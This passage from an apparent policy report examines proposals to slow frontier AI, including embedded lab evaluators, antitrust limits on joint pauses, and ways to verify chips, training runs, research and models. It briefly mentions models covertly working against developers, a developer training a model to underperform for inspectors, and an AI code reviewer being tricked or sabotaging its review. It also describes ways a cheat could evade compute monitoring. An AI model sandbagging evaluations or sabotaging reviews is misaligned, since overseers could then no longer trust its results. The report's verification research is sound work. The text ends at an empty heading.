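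Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law with five elements. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to independent tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* adds that the government could block unsafe models, as Amodei had already proposed in June, and that labs would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

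The most specific part, the limit on self-improvement, would require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days after training a powerful model before using it to develop a more capable one. This would give people time to study each model before it helped design the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which it may use the new model for safety work but not for research aimed at making future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work. The rule also seems to let researchers keep using older models, so it probably slows them by less than two weeks.

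Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, and undesirable, because he expects great benefits and believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he does not think the voluntary measures are enough. The blogger thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

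### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem of trust. In Amodei's plan, they check whether a lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the lab's training process and its finished models. If labs ever agree to slow down, the evaluators could also confirm that each lab is doing so.

When a lab admits outside evaluators, it chooses who they are. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

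Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access soon after Amodei did. OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that their access is much more restricted than Altman's promise implied. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models might covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares three of the arrangements.

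| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Selected models, alignment tests, test results and approved staff |
| **Limits on access** | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
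| **Publication** | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or practices | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Apollo can publish information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These terms give readers some idea of what is missing, but not enough to judge its importance.

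The other two arrangements at OpenAI are also narrow. METR is studying misbehaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, as thezvi points out, and that was the first job on Amodei's list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages.

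OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, in which the labs agreed to independent assessment. Thezvi thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord but falls well short of what Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. If so, OpenAI could cite the accord as a standard that was easier to meet than his promise.

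Payment is another weak point. Anthropic pays its first named embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess. Nonprofits in talks with Anthropic would use their own funds. METR can probably afford to, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But Sacks denies that METR is independent, because he considers it too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic's criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), include a ban on holding equity in the company under review, but this would not rule out the looser ties that Sacks has in mind.

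In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that voluntary evaluators will fail even if they start out independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn far less than the engineers they work beside to eventually apply for jobs at the lab. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

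OpenAI's early terms support Karpf's argument about state backing, because the company narrowed the access after its chief executive had promised more. METR's right to publish at Anthropic is some evidence against his argument. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. No one yet knows whether METR will publish something that seriously damages Anthropic, or whether it would keep its access afterwards.

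Evaluators of this kind could be quite useful for an agreement between American labs. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so with wider access it could tell each that the other had slowed down, without revealing either lab's trade secrets. It would be much less useful for convincing the Chinese government, because it is an American nonprofit that works at the labs' invitation and the Chinese government had no part in choosing it.

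### Why rivals cannot simply agree

A lab can slow down alone without breaking competition law, but an agreement between labs to slow down might break it. Felstead explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. A court could put a joint pause in that category because the labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

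The risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other labs pause work on similar models. They resume once someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

If each lab decides for itself whether to join, there is no agreement for a court to punish. A formal contract between the labs carries the most legal risk. In a third version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output.

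For a pause to work, labs would need to commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating. But a court would look for much the same conduct as evidence of an illegal cartel.

Labs that agreed to pause together might not be able to defend themselves in an antitrust case by citing safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to a closely monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who have no dealings with the labs. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out. It could owe three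 times the damages it caused, and even a friendly federal government could not stop state attorneys general from suing.

New guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the legal uncertainty, and the two agencies have opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors. Felstead's cleaner solution is for Congress to require labs to stop when their models cross certain capability thresholds, since labs that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. Congress could also do this through a law that carries out a treaty, but it doesn't need a treaty. American competition law is therefore an obstacle to private agreements between labs and a good argument for national legislation, but a much weaker argument for an international body.

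### Who should set the pace

Sacks rejects the idea that the labs need help. He told Anthropic and OpenAI, as the leaders in the field, to "go ahead" and slow down without asking for permission. If they refuse unless they get the regulation they prefer, he will take that as proof of regulatory capture, in which companies keep out competitors by using the rules meant to restrain them. He had already objected in August to what he called "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China, as Fortune (2026) reported.

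Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the economic case for his suspicion. An audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company, so a large lab can afford it more easily than a start-up can. Anthropic answers, in a post on X that The Code archived, that its proposals slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. It notes that California's SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its strictest duties, and that the tests Anthropic favours are tougher for the most advanced models. An exemption addresses the cost to start-ups, but not Karpf's complaint that Anthropic wants the government to require practices it already follows, which would cost rivals more than they would cost Anthropic.

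Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also implied in September that the industry does not need to slow down together, and he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If Meta acts on Zuckerberg's apparent view, the other labs will have to leave it out of any voluntary agreement or persuade it otherwise.

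Sacks is right that the labs could do much more on their own. OpenAI could let its assessors read internal messages and talk to any employee who agreed. Anthropic could hire evaluators that do no other business with it. Both could promise to tell the victims of a breach within days. These measures would cost money and might put some trade secrets at risk, but none of them requires a rival to do the same. Labs that have not taken them have mostly chosen not to. An American law could require all of them.

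No law prevents Anthropic from adopting the 90-day wait that it wants Congress to impose, but it chose 14 days. With a longer wait, it could quickly fall further behind any rivals that did not wait. Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and Google claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google's releases also weaken Sacks's premise that Anthropic and OpenAI are the whole frontier. If Anthropic waited 90 days on its own, it might soon no longer be a leading lab, and its restraint would then matter less.

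Neither lab can make Google, Meta or a Chinese company wait. Congress could bind Google and Meta, which would also remove the competition-law problem. Amodei and Sacks disagree about China. Sacks thinks it is very unlikely to join a global agreement, and he fears that American rules would give it the advantage. Amodei wants to seek an agreement while keeping the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips. He believes America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions in the meantime. But by his own estimate, the year or two he would like for safety research would use up that lead.

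## Engineering studies of checks on chips and training runs

The agreements that Amodei wants with authoritarian governments depend on verification. Amodo Design, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment, gives examples of what one government might want another to prove in its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. These include that its chips are running only finished models, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Engineers have mostly looked for ways to prove such claims by monitoring compute, the chips and processing that AI needs.

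### Why inspectors would start with chips

A lab needs data, algorithms and compute to train a model. It can copy data and algorithms and hide the copies, but someone has to make, ship, house and power the chips. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a cluster of 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts. A site that uses that much power is hard to hide from satellites or from its electricity supplier.

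In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three Berkeley academics point out that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips.

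China is a partial exception. Chris McGuire, a former US official, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that China designs and makes its own AI chips in a separate production system. He rates Huawei's best chip at the time as slightly worse than Nvidia's H100 in its specifications and probably much worse in use. But a lab can, within limits, make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories as well as ASML's sales records.

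Anthropic is less confident that chips are easy to police. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," the company wrote in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). One reason is that the chips have many uses, and a satellite photograph of a data centre can't show whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

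### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. An H100-class chip can do about 10¹⁵ of them per second. In training it might reach 40% of that speed, because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 289,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 chips about 145 days.

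The second run is roughly the size of today's largest. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and one of the three academics in Mint, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. He thinks it would be very hard to disguise such a run as some other use of the chips.

A lower limit is harder to police because a smaller cluster can exceed it. The table shows how many H100-class chips it would take to reach each limit in 90 days, and how many clusters of that size a million chips would make.

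| Limit on a training run (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Power drawn | Most clusters of that size per million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 161,000 | 225 MW | 6 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 31 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 311 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | about 3,100 |

The last column is a maximum, since owners put many of their chips in much larger clusters. Still, each tenfold cut in the limit means inspectors have to watch sites a tenth of the size, and there are many more small sites than large ones. Cheats could also use fewer chips by training for longer. About 80 chips running for a year are enough for 10²⁴ FLOP, and they would use no more electricity than a modest office building.

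### Counting the chips and looking for missing ones

*The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a regime that would make inspection easier. Governments would ban training runs above a compute limit and move every sizeable cluster into monitored data centres. They would track chip production so that only those centres received new chips, and restrict research that might undermine the limit.

Each government would first declare its chips and their locations. Inspectors would then visit to count the chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, thinks such visits could start almost immediately with existing technology. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, condenses a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart.

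Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips on a list are missing or fake, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A sample from the list cannot reveal chips that the government left off it, so inspectors would also compare the declarations with manufacturers' records. The number of chips ever made, minus the number destroyed, should equal the number declared.

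Between visits, chips could help to confirm their own location. Several servers send a chip a signal and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Adding a delay can make a chip seem further away but not closer. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, but MIRI warns that current chips are not secure enough to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key, which would let another device answer from the declared location.

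Fithian expects few chips to escape a census. He argues that a company that spends $10 million on computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities, because otherwise it would lose a large tax saving. *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) cites an analysis that Krueger worked on with Fithian and others, which suggests that more than 99.9% of existing chips could be located and governed.

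Smuggling cases give some reason to doubt this. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, notes that American export controls govern chip sales but don't verify where the chips end up. In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Investigators in such cases have worked out what happened from shipping and payment records, but only months or years later.

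By one estimate, Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips. They probably went to many buyers, but a single buyer with all of them could have done a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in nine days and a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 14 months.

China has no duty to help enforce American export controls. Under a treaty it would have to search for undeclared chips, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites, so smuggling should be harder than it is now. But a government that decided to cheat could hide chips better than a smuggler.

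If the world had 20 million H100-class chips, a census that found 99.9% of them would still miss 20,000. A government that held all the missing chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about two weeks, but a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would take two years. Such a census could therefore be used to enforce a limit near today's frontier, but not one fifty times lower.

### Telling training from ordinary use

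Counting chips does not show whether they are training a model or answering customers' requests. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results before the next step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Customers' requests arrive less regularly, and answering them moves much less data between chips. MIRI suggests that inspectors could learn these patterns from sample workloads and then monitor a data centre from outside. They could also cap the speed of the connections between clusters, which would make a large training run difficult.

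*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a passive power meter outside the chips could detect synchronised training hidden within a workload declared as inference. Only varying the real work done in each training step weakened the detector, and a determined cheat could presumably learn to do this. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a finer measurement, the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings cover training, inference and work unrelated to AI, and in some of them the experimenter hid bursts of training within declared inference. The study covers only one type of chip on a test bench, where conditions are very different from those in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

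If meters at 1,000 sites each gave one result a day and were wrong 1% of the time, inspectors would get about ten false alarms a day. MIRI also considers indirect methods like these difficult to protect against deliberate deception. A suspicious reading would therefore be a reason to check the site's records.

### Re-running part of a training run

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit described how such records might work. In his scheme, software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The lab keeps enough information about the run to show inspectors how it produced those weights. Shavit also wanted authorities to monitor the chip supply chain, because a lab could otherwise train on chips that nobody knew about.

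Later that year Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested ways to catch a lab that faked its training records. One check relied on the fact that models tend to memorise recent training data briefly. If a model at some stage of training shows no sign of having just seen the data listed in the record, the record is probably false. Another check made the lab commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, so that it could not pick convenient ones afterwards. In experiments these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier research on proving how a model was trained.

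Inspectors can also repeat parts of the training. The lab divides a run into segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each. An inspector picks a segment at random, loads the starting weights, runs the recorded code on the recorded data and compares the result with the saved end weights. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified segment, the inspector needs to check 29 segments if the lab has falsified 10% of them, and about 300 if it has falsified 1%.

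The compute needed to repeat segments depends on their size. If the lab divides a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP into 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3% of the original compute, which would take 10,000 chips 43 days. With 100,000 segments, repeating 300 takes a tenth as long, but the lab has to store ten times as many copies of the weights.

Recomputation has two other difficulties. First, chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation because rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. An inspector has to tolerate these small differences while still detecting real changes. Second, a perfect match proves only that the declared run took place. If the records left 10% of the chips' time unexplained during a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lab could have used that time for a secret run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

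Engineers are now building these systems. Amodo Design is working on a recomputation pilot on a rack of H200 chips, with devices that copy the network traffic. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which should make the test more convincing than one run by the equipment's designers. Amodo reports no results from either project yet.

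### What the Oxford Martin study judged possible

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) examines under which AI agreements states could verify each other's compliance. It concludes that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

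It reaches this conclusion despite four pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that labs can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly, so that the same chips produce much more capable models. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work.

Harack and colleagues do not think spying would be enough. Satellites and intelligence agencies can help find undeclared sites, but they cannot reliably detect everything another country computes, so the inspected country has to cooperate. Human inspectors and interviews would be comparatively quick to arrange, but Harack and colleagues do not consider them reliable enough to support an agreement on their own.

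Adding new checking functions to AI chips would take years and might need the help of Nvidia and Huawei. Nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so the inspected country could not be sure that the new functions had no secret purpose. Separate equipment elsewhere in the data centre avoids much of this problem because it can use older, simpler chips, which the two sides could inspect or manufacture together. According to the study, engineers might design, build and install such equipment in as little as several months.

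Secrecy is the main political difficulty, since a country has to prove what it is computing without giving away its models or military plans. The study's answer has three steps:

1. As the data centre works, trusted hardware produces a cryptographic commitment. This is a short string of characters calculated from the data. It doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
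2. The operator later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment.
3. The same computers check whether the work followed the rules. The two countries see the result but not the data.

In one version, the commitments come from "confidential computing", a security feature already in some leading chips. In the other, they come from new network equipment that covers all the traffic between chips. A country could use both, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the whole system.

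Much of this still needs to be invented or tested. The study's research priorities include finding out whether confidential computing can resist extremely sophisticated attacks, building the network equipment, learning to inspect data-centre hardware and planning the neutral data centre. The five-year estimate is therefore a forecast about engineering that nobody has yet done at scale.

The study is much more pessimistic about AI in weapons. It predicts only limited verification of detailed rules for these weapons, even after five years of work, because the weapons are mobile and armies would not want rivals to examine them. Robust agreements against creating cyberweapons are also infeasible, according to the study, since states can develop and stockpile them in secret. A treaty might therefore constrain a lab's commercial data centres more easily than its military work. The study recommends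 that governments keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors can visit the facilities later.

MIRI's review recommends many of the same methods and also says that the chips now on sale may not be secure enough against a hostile state. It seems more optimistic about timing because it considers inspections that only count chips, which could begin soon. The Oxford study's five years apply to checking what the chips do. Scher co-wrote both the Oxford study and the paper that MIRI summarises, so the two sources are not independent. He, Abecassis and colleagues also wrote MIRI's draft treaty, which makes verification a key part because the parties do not trust one another.

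### Chips that can run a model but not train one

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Krueger, Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed a way to reduce the need for these checks. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. Governments would gradually retire the old chips. The researchers call this a hardwired pause and think it could last about ten years.

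A model answers a question by passing it forward through weights that stay fixed. Training also works backwards from the model's errors to adjust the weights. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs, and its designers could also make it run only models that regulators had approved. In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds a model's weights into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but new models soon make them obsolete, so few buyers want them. A pause on new models would make these chips a better investment.

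These chips would make an agreement easier to check and harder to leave. Inspectors would not have to work out what each new chip was doing, and a thief or smuggler could not use one to train a new frontier model. A government that abandoned the agreement after the old chips were gone would have to manufacture chips that could train models before it could start a large training run.

Until then it would still have the old chips, and inspectors would have to watch them with methods that engineers are still developing. Fithian accepts that these methods will take time to become reliable, but he thinks early versions could detect a run as large as Astra's. Krueger writes that the plan would work "without trusting China", which is true only in a narrow sense, because the plan still depends on China agreeing to the pause and admitting inspectors. Holliday told Nautilus that the researchers studied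 only a case in which the United States and China each want to pause if they can be confident that the other is pausing too.

The chips would also have to resist conversion to training. Some companies already sell chips that specialise in inference, and MIRI warns that a determined state might be able to train on them, though inefficiently. Inference chips that can run any model could also help a cheat with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. The inference chips could produce the attempts while a smaller number of hidden training chips adjusted the weights. Chips that accept only approved models would largely prevent this, because they could not run the updated versions.

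Strict chips also have disadvantages. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in a model whose weights were built into a circuit, fixing it might require replacing the chip. Mint adds that the makers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Scientists would still need to train models, so the Berkeley academics suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where chips capable of training would do only declared and transparent work.

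### Smaller runs and less time to respond

Someone hiding a training run could split it across several small sites. Ten sites with 320 chips each could together complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 90 days if splitting it lost no efficiency. No site's power use would stand out, but the sites would have to exchange data over a network that inspectors might be able to monitor. The Oxford study therefore assumes that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

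MIRI thinks that most processors outside data centres are too weak to need monitoring for now, but Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful consumer graphics chips, which are used for gaming, are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Smugglers seem to want them too. The servers in the Californian indictment allegedly contained gaming chips as well as Nvidia's data-centre models. A limit that covered gaming chips would apply to many more owners, including private individuals.

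Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on compute. Suppose researchers halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After five years, a model that once took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵. A government with 10,000 hidden chips would have needed four years to train the original model, but would need only about 45 days to train its equivalent five years later. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would give them more sites to watch.

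Inspectors also have to discover a breach in time for other countries to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up secretly, but two years later it would need fewer than six months.

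As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to make the agreement. These figures come from assumed costs and benefits, so they are not predictions, but they show why cheaper and faster checks matter. The model also suggests another advantage of inference-only chips. If countries stopped adding chips that can train, the time to respond would shrink only as algorithms improved.

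### Which checks a lab cannot supply

A lab could adopt several of these measures immediately. It could publish a list of its chips, save records of every training run, install power meters and let outside evaluators repeat a sample of the work. These steps would provide good evidence about the chips it declared but much weaker evidence that it had no others, because only chipmakers, electricity companies, and customs and tax officials hold the records that could reveal undeclared chips.

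Within its own borders, a government can obtain those records, search buildings, make chipmakers report their sales and require every lab to keep the same logs. The United States could therefore verify a common limit on American labs without a treaty. MIRI considers some of the tools excessive for domestic use, because companies are usually less hostile and less willing to break the law than foreign states.

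No American law can send inspectors into Chinese data centres and chip factories, and China is unlikely to admit them unless its own inspectors can visit American ones. China may have even more reason than the United States to insist on inspections. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. If so, a 1% error in the American count could hide far more chips than a 1% error in the Chinese count.

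The two countries could exchange inspectors without a standing organisation, but they would need one to run the neutral data centre, because the centre would hold both countries' most valuable secrets and neither could be allowed to control it. Someone acceptable to both would have to guard the building, maintain the computers and approve every software change for as long as the agreement lasted.

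## Studies of checks on models, research and staff

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what people had learned to do with them. A small team might discover an algorithm that makes a permitted training run as powerful as a forbidden one, and a model trained before an agreement began can still be dangerous. Inspectors would therefore have to examine research projects and finished models, and talk to the people who work on them.

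### Which research inspectors would look for

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on research that makes frontier AI more capable. His example is MIRI's draft treaty, which he co-wrote, but he leaves open exactly which research a treaty should ban.

Scher calls an organisation high-risk if it is relatively likely to do banned research that matters, either because its lawful work is similar or because it has the necessary experts and resources. OpenAI and Anthropic would both qualify. They would have to stop research on frontier capabilities and accept monitoring, but they could still sell access to their existing models. Scher also worries about secret government projects with hidden data centres, and about academics or small groups who continue banned research out of conviction.

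Scher thinks inspectors could find such research, first because most new ideas in AI need testing on chips. But the tests can be very small. In a study he cites, his co-author Barnett found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-class chips to develop. Eight such chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. The 20,000 chips that a 99.9% census could miss would be enough for 2,500 such clusters.

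Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them. Industry practitioners report that many ideas work well in small tests and then fail at scale. A secret team with eight chips could develop promising methods but would have trouble telling which would improve a frontier model.

The second reason is that few people can do this work, so an inspectorate could keep track of them. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate. Counting only technical staff at frontier labs gives thousands, while counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company gives tens of millions, which would be too many to track.

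Automation could undermine this second reason. Once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any experts. AI systems are easy to copy, and the smaller ones run on consumer hardware. However, Scher argues that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

He also expects a ban to discourage most researchers and investors, whether or not inspectors catch anyone. He guesses informally that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level. If effort is proportional to staff, 30,000 researchers would become 300 to 3,000, still enough for a serious project if one government employs most of them.

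### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 methods, in four groups.

| What the methods cover | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, registration of research plans |
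| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, screening of what people ask models to do |
| The spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for weights, algorithms and data |

For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks. An AI system would read a lab's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether it had found something forbidden, so the lab's trade secrets would stay inside the lab. Inspectors would still need proof that the system had read all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the review.

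Another check could catch a secret team when it tries to use what it has learned. If the team finds a better training method on its eight chips, it still needs a large cluster to build a frontier model with that method, and inspectors would monitor almost all large clusters. They would review the code for each large training run and ask where any unfamiliar method came from. This check fails if the team's government also has a large secret data centre, which Scher regards as the hardest problem of all.

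Scher gives no detection rates for these methods and reports no experiments that could supply them, such as hiding forbidden work in a large body of code and counting how often reviewers find it. He ranks the methods by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks, and says he remains uncertain how easy verification would be. His catalogue can guide research, but a government could not yet use it to decide whether a ban was safe to sign.

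A single government could apply many of these methods to its own labs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Congress could order something similar for AI. American police can already search a laboratory with a warrant. International inspectors have no such powers unless the host country grants them. Scher suggests warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted, or short-notice inspections that a government may not refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for such inspections, but no government has ever requested one.

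An international inspectorate would add the most where a government is hiding its own project, which is also where Scher's methods are weakest.

### Testing a model without handing it over

Finished models pose a different problem. Suppose Chinese inspectors want to know whether an American model can help terrorists make a pathogen. The lab will not hand over the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer could train its model to underperform on the inspectors' questions, so the inspectors will not share them with the lab.

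A secure enclave could keep the lab's model weights secret from the inspectors and the inspectors' questions secret from the lab. It is a sealed part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from the computer's owner. Each side loads its data in encrypted form. The enclave then runs the questions through the model and releases only the score, with a certificate that identifies the code it ran.

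*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial run by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model, and AISI supplied biology questions that Anthropic could not see. The procedure worked, and the test took under two hours to run. But the model was GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and both it and the questions were already public, so neither side had secrets to protect.

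The inspectors also need to know that the lab tested the same model it uses. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a model's weights, much like the cryptographic commitments that could protect training records. If the fingerprint from the enclave matches one from the lab's commercial servers, the weights are the same. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose checking the code as well as the weights.

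With exact matching, inspectors would have to test every new version of a model or allow some changes without a test, because even the smallest update changes the model's fingerprint. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a more tolerant check. If two models' answers differ enough, their internal calculations must differ too, so a customer can detect that a company has swapped in a substantially different model. A smaller change might go undetected, even if it made the model more likely to help with one dangerous task.

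Enclaves would be useful even within one country, since labs worry about leaks to any outsider. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, makes that argument about proprietary systems in general. But an American agency could require a lab to let agency staff test the model on the lab's own computers, and punish any who leaked information. Inspectors who answer to several states would depend much more on the hardware. If the enclave ran on Nvidia chips, China would have to trust an American company's product to report accurately on an American model. In any case, Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could resist a well-resourced state.

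Any government can download and test open-weight models without the developer's permission. AISI tested two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

### What British evaluators found in December 2026

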